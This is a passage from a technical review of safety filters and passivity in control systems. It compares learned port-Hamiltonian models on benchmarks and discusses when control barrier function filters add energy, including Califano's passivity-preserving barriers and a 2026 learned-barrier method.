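For the mass, spring and damper, the formula gives 4v²/|v| = 4|v|, which shrinks to zero near the turning points, so ρ is zero. Near rest, even a small push can add energy faster than the damper removes it, so no level set of the mechanical energy can withstand every small force. If a model of such a machine has a positive ρ, either the model also dissipates energy through coordinates other than momentum, or the numerical search for the minimum missed the turning points. In the first case, the latent coordinates are not simply position and momentum, and ε is not a limit in joules on the machine.

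The table compares the model with the best published results and with portHNN-u, an earlier port-Hamiltonian network. Errors are in each benchmark's own units, so they can only be compared within a row. The radii are normalised values of ρ.

| Test | Published error | portHNN-u error | New model's error | portHNN-u radius | New model's radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverbox circuit | 0.293 | 47.8 | 0.422 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
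| Coupled electric drives | 0.054 | 0.217 | 0.064 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Duffing oscillator | – | 0.254 | 0.048 | 0.0005 | 0.4 |
| Three-link pendulum | 0.051 | 0.276 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Small drone, 0.5 s | 13.7 | – | 12.5 | – | 0.06 |
| Small drone, 5 s | 1,364 | – | 369 | – | 0.06 |

The new model predicts well, and its radii are 10 to 800 times those of portHNN-u. But a larger radius means the model is more heavily damped, which is an advantage only if the real system is equally damped. On the Duffing oscillator, the radius shrinks as the energy level approaches the hump between the two wells, because the gradient of H vanishes at the top of the hump and the dissipation falls faster than the output as the gradient shrinks.

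The drone test shows most clearly that the guarantee covers the model's predicted trajectory and not the real drone, which could still leave the certified region. Betteti and colleagues trained their model on 0.5 s flight segments and used it to predict 5 s of flight. On a flight pattern absent from the training data, an unconstrained network was more accurate over the first half-second, but its error then grew rapidly. The new model's error levelled off, and its predicted path stayed in the certified region. Because that region is bounded, the prediction error will always be bounded if the drone's own motion is, so the levelling off is weak evidence of accuracy.

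Betteti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give a version that subtracts the worst effect of model error from the dissipation. For example, if the dissipation is 1 and |y| is 2 at the worst point on the boundary, an error that can add energy at a rate of 0.4 reduces the tolerated input there from 0.5 to 0.3. The error bound is harder to establish here than for a model in physical coordinates because no sensor measures z.

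### When the filter adds energy

A barrier can also conflict with passivity, because a filter may have to push the machine to keep it within the limits. Califano (2023), in *Passivity-Preserving Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, calculates how much energy it adds. Let Ψ be dh/dt + α(h) under the original command, and let b = gᵀ∇h be the direction of input that raises h fastest. If Ψ is negative, the filter adds the input −bΨ/|b|², which supplies the power

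P = −(yᵀb)Ψ/|b|².

Since −Ψ is positive, the filter adds energy whenever it has to push in the direction of motion to raise h. If the original loop is passive with storage function S and dissipation d, the filtered loop is passive with the same S exactly when P ≤ d wherever the filter acts.

Another common way to handle a position limit is to use dh/dt + 5h as the barrier, which limits the speed of approach. Suppose a filter uses this barrier, with α also equal to 5 per second, to keep the mass on its spring at least 0.1 m to the left of its rest position. The mass is at q = −0.12 m and moving left at 0.1 m/s. It is moving away from the limit, but the stretched spring is about to pull it back, so the filter pushes it further left with 3.4 N. The condition fails because the filter supplies 0.34 W while the damper removes only 0.04 W.

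Even so, this filtered mass is passive. The filter acts like a spring anchored at the limit and a stronger damper, and v² + 25(q + 0.1)² is a valid storage function. Califano's condition is exact only for the storage function the designer started with.

With two moving parts, the filter can make the loop active. Suppose a spring of 20 N/m connects the mass to a second, identical one. While the filter acts, it overrides the connecting spring's force on the first mass, but the second mass still feels that spring. If someone slowly moves the pair so that the two positions trace a square of 0.1 m by 0.1 m, they gain 0.2 J per circuit in one direction. They can repeat the circuit indefinitely, so no storage function with a lower bound exists.

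Califano identifies a family of barriers that avoid the problem in fully actuated mechanical systems:

h = −K(q, p) + (any smooth function of position) + constant.

Raising h then means slowing down, so b = −y and P = Ψ. Because Ψ is negative whenever the filter acts, the filter behaves as a damper that switches on near the limit. The family includes caps on kinetic or total energy and the position barrier with braking force c. Califano simulated the filter on a frictionless cart with a hanging pole, using a virtual spring to pull the cart towards a target. The cart and pole started with 3 J of energy, and the filter removed energy whenever their kinetic energy approached the cap. A lower cap left smaller oscillations.

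For a cap on total energy, Califano's formula for P has a sign error in the damping term. With the sign corrected, Ψ = d + α(h), which is never negative below the cap. The filter therefore stays inactive until outside energy pushes the machine over the cap, as expected for a passive loop.

The result may not carry over to a learned energy function, because b in Leung and Paré's tightened barrier also depends on how σ changes with momentum. Suppose the true and predicted velocities are both 0.1 m/s, but λσ falls by 0.15 J for each kg·m/s of extra momentum because faster motion brings the machine closer to recorded states. Raising h then requires speeding up, so if the filter acts there, it adds energy and moves the machine toward states where the model's uncertainty is lower. Leung and Paré prove that the machine stays within its limits but make no claim about passivity under the filter.

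### Training a barrier to preserve passivity

Califano's barriers take no account of how strong the motors are. In 2026, Maiani, Baldisseri and Pietrabissa, in *A Machine Learning approach to passivity-preserving safety-critical control*, trained barriers to satisfy his condition and the motor limits together. They assume that the equations of motion and the storage function are known, and learn only the barrier:

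φ = dh/dt + γh − N(x).

N is a neural network whose output cannot be negative, so it can shrink the allowed set but not enlarge it. The training loss rewards a large allowed set and penalises violations of P ≤ d and of the motor limits. It applies these penalties at the worst of 1,000 states sampled near the boundary. Unlike Califano's family, the learned barrier may add energy, provided that the loop dissipates at least as much. This gives the barrier more freedom but makes the certificate depend on the damping.

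In the first test, a simulated cart carrying a hanging pole moved at 3.5 m/s towards a wall 1.5 m away, with motor limits of 25 in each direction of control.

| Barrier | Within motor limits | Storage function never rose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Learned, motor limits only | Yes | No |
| Califano's, with kinetic energy | No | Yes |
| Learned, both conditions | Yes | Yes |

The comparison with Califano's barrier depends on one setting, c. Maiani and colleagues used c = 100, which requires a braking force of up to about 100 N, four times the limit. The cart and pole start with 12.25 J of kinetic energy, so with c = 20 braking would have started about 0.6 m from the wall and needed roughly 20 N. The learned barrier was also conservative and kept the cart well away from the wall.

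In the second test, a two-joint arm had to pass a round obstacle. Each link was 0.35 m long and weighed 5 kg. The storage function rose with the barrier trained only for motor limits, but not with Califano's barrier or the one trained for both conditions. The arm took about twice as long to pass the obstacle with Califano's barrier as with the one trained for both conditions, because Califano's barrier removed nearly all the arm's kinetic energy on approach. The learned unsafe region was about twice the size of the obstacle. The task was fairly easy, since the arm reaches 0.70 m and the obstacle begins about 0.65 m from its base.

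Training enforces the passivity condition only through a penalty at sampled states, although Maiani and colleagues call it a hard constraint. With a suitable learning rate, all 20 training runs met the stopping criterion, which shows that the method trains reliably but does not certify the result. Each energy plot follows a single starting state. Both machines have only four state variables, so the grid and solver methods for learned storage functions could check the condition over the whole region.
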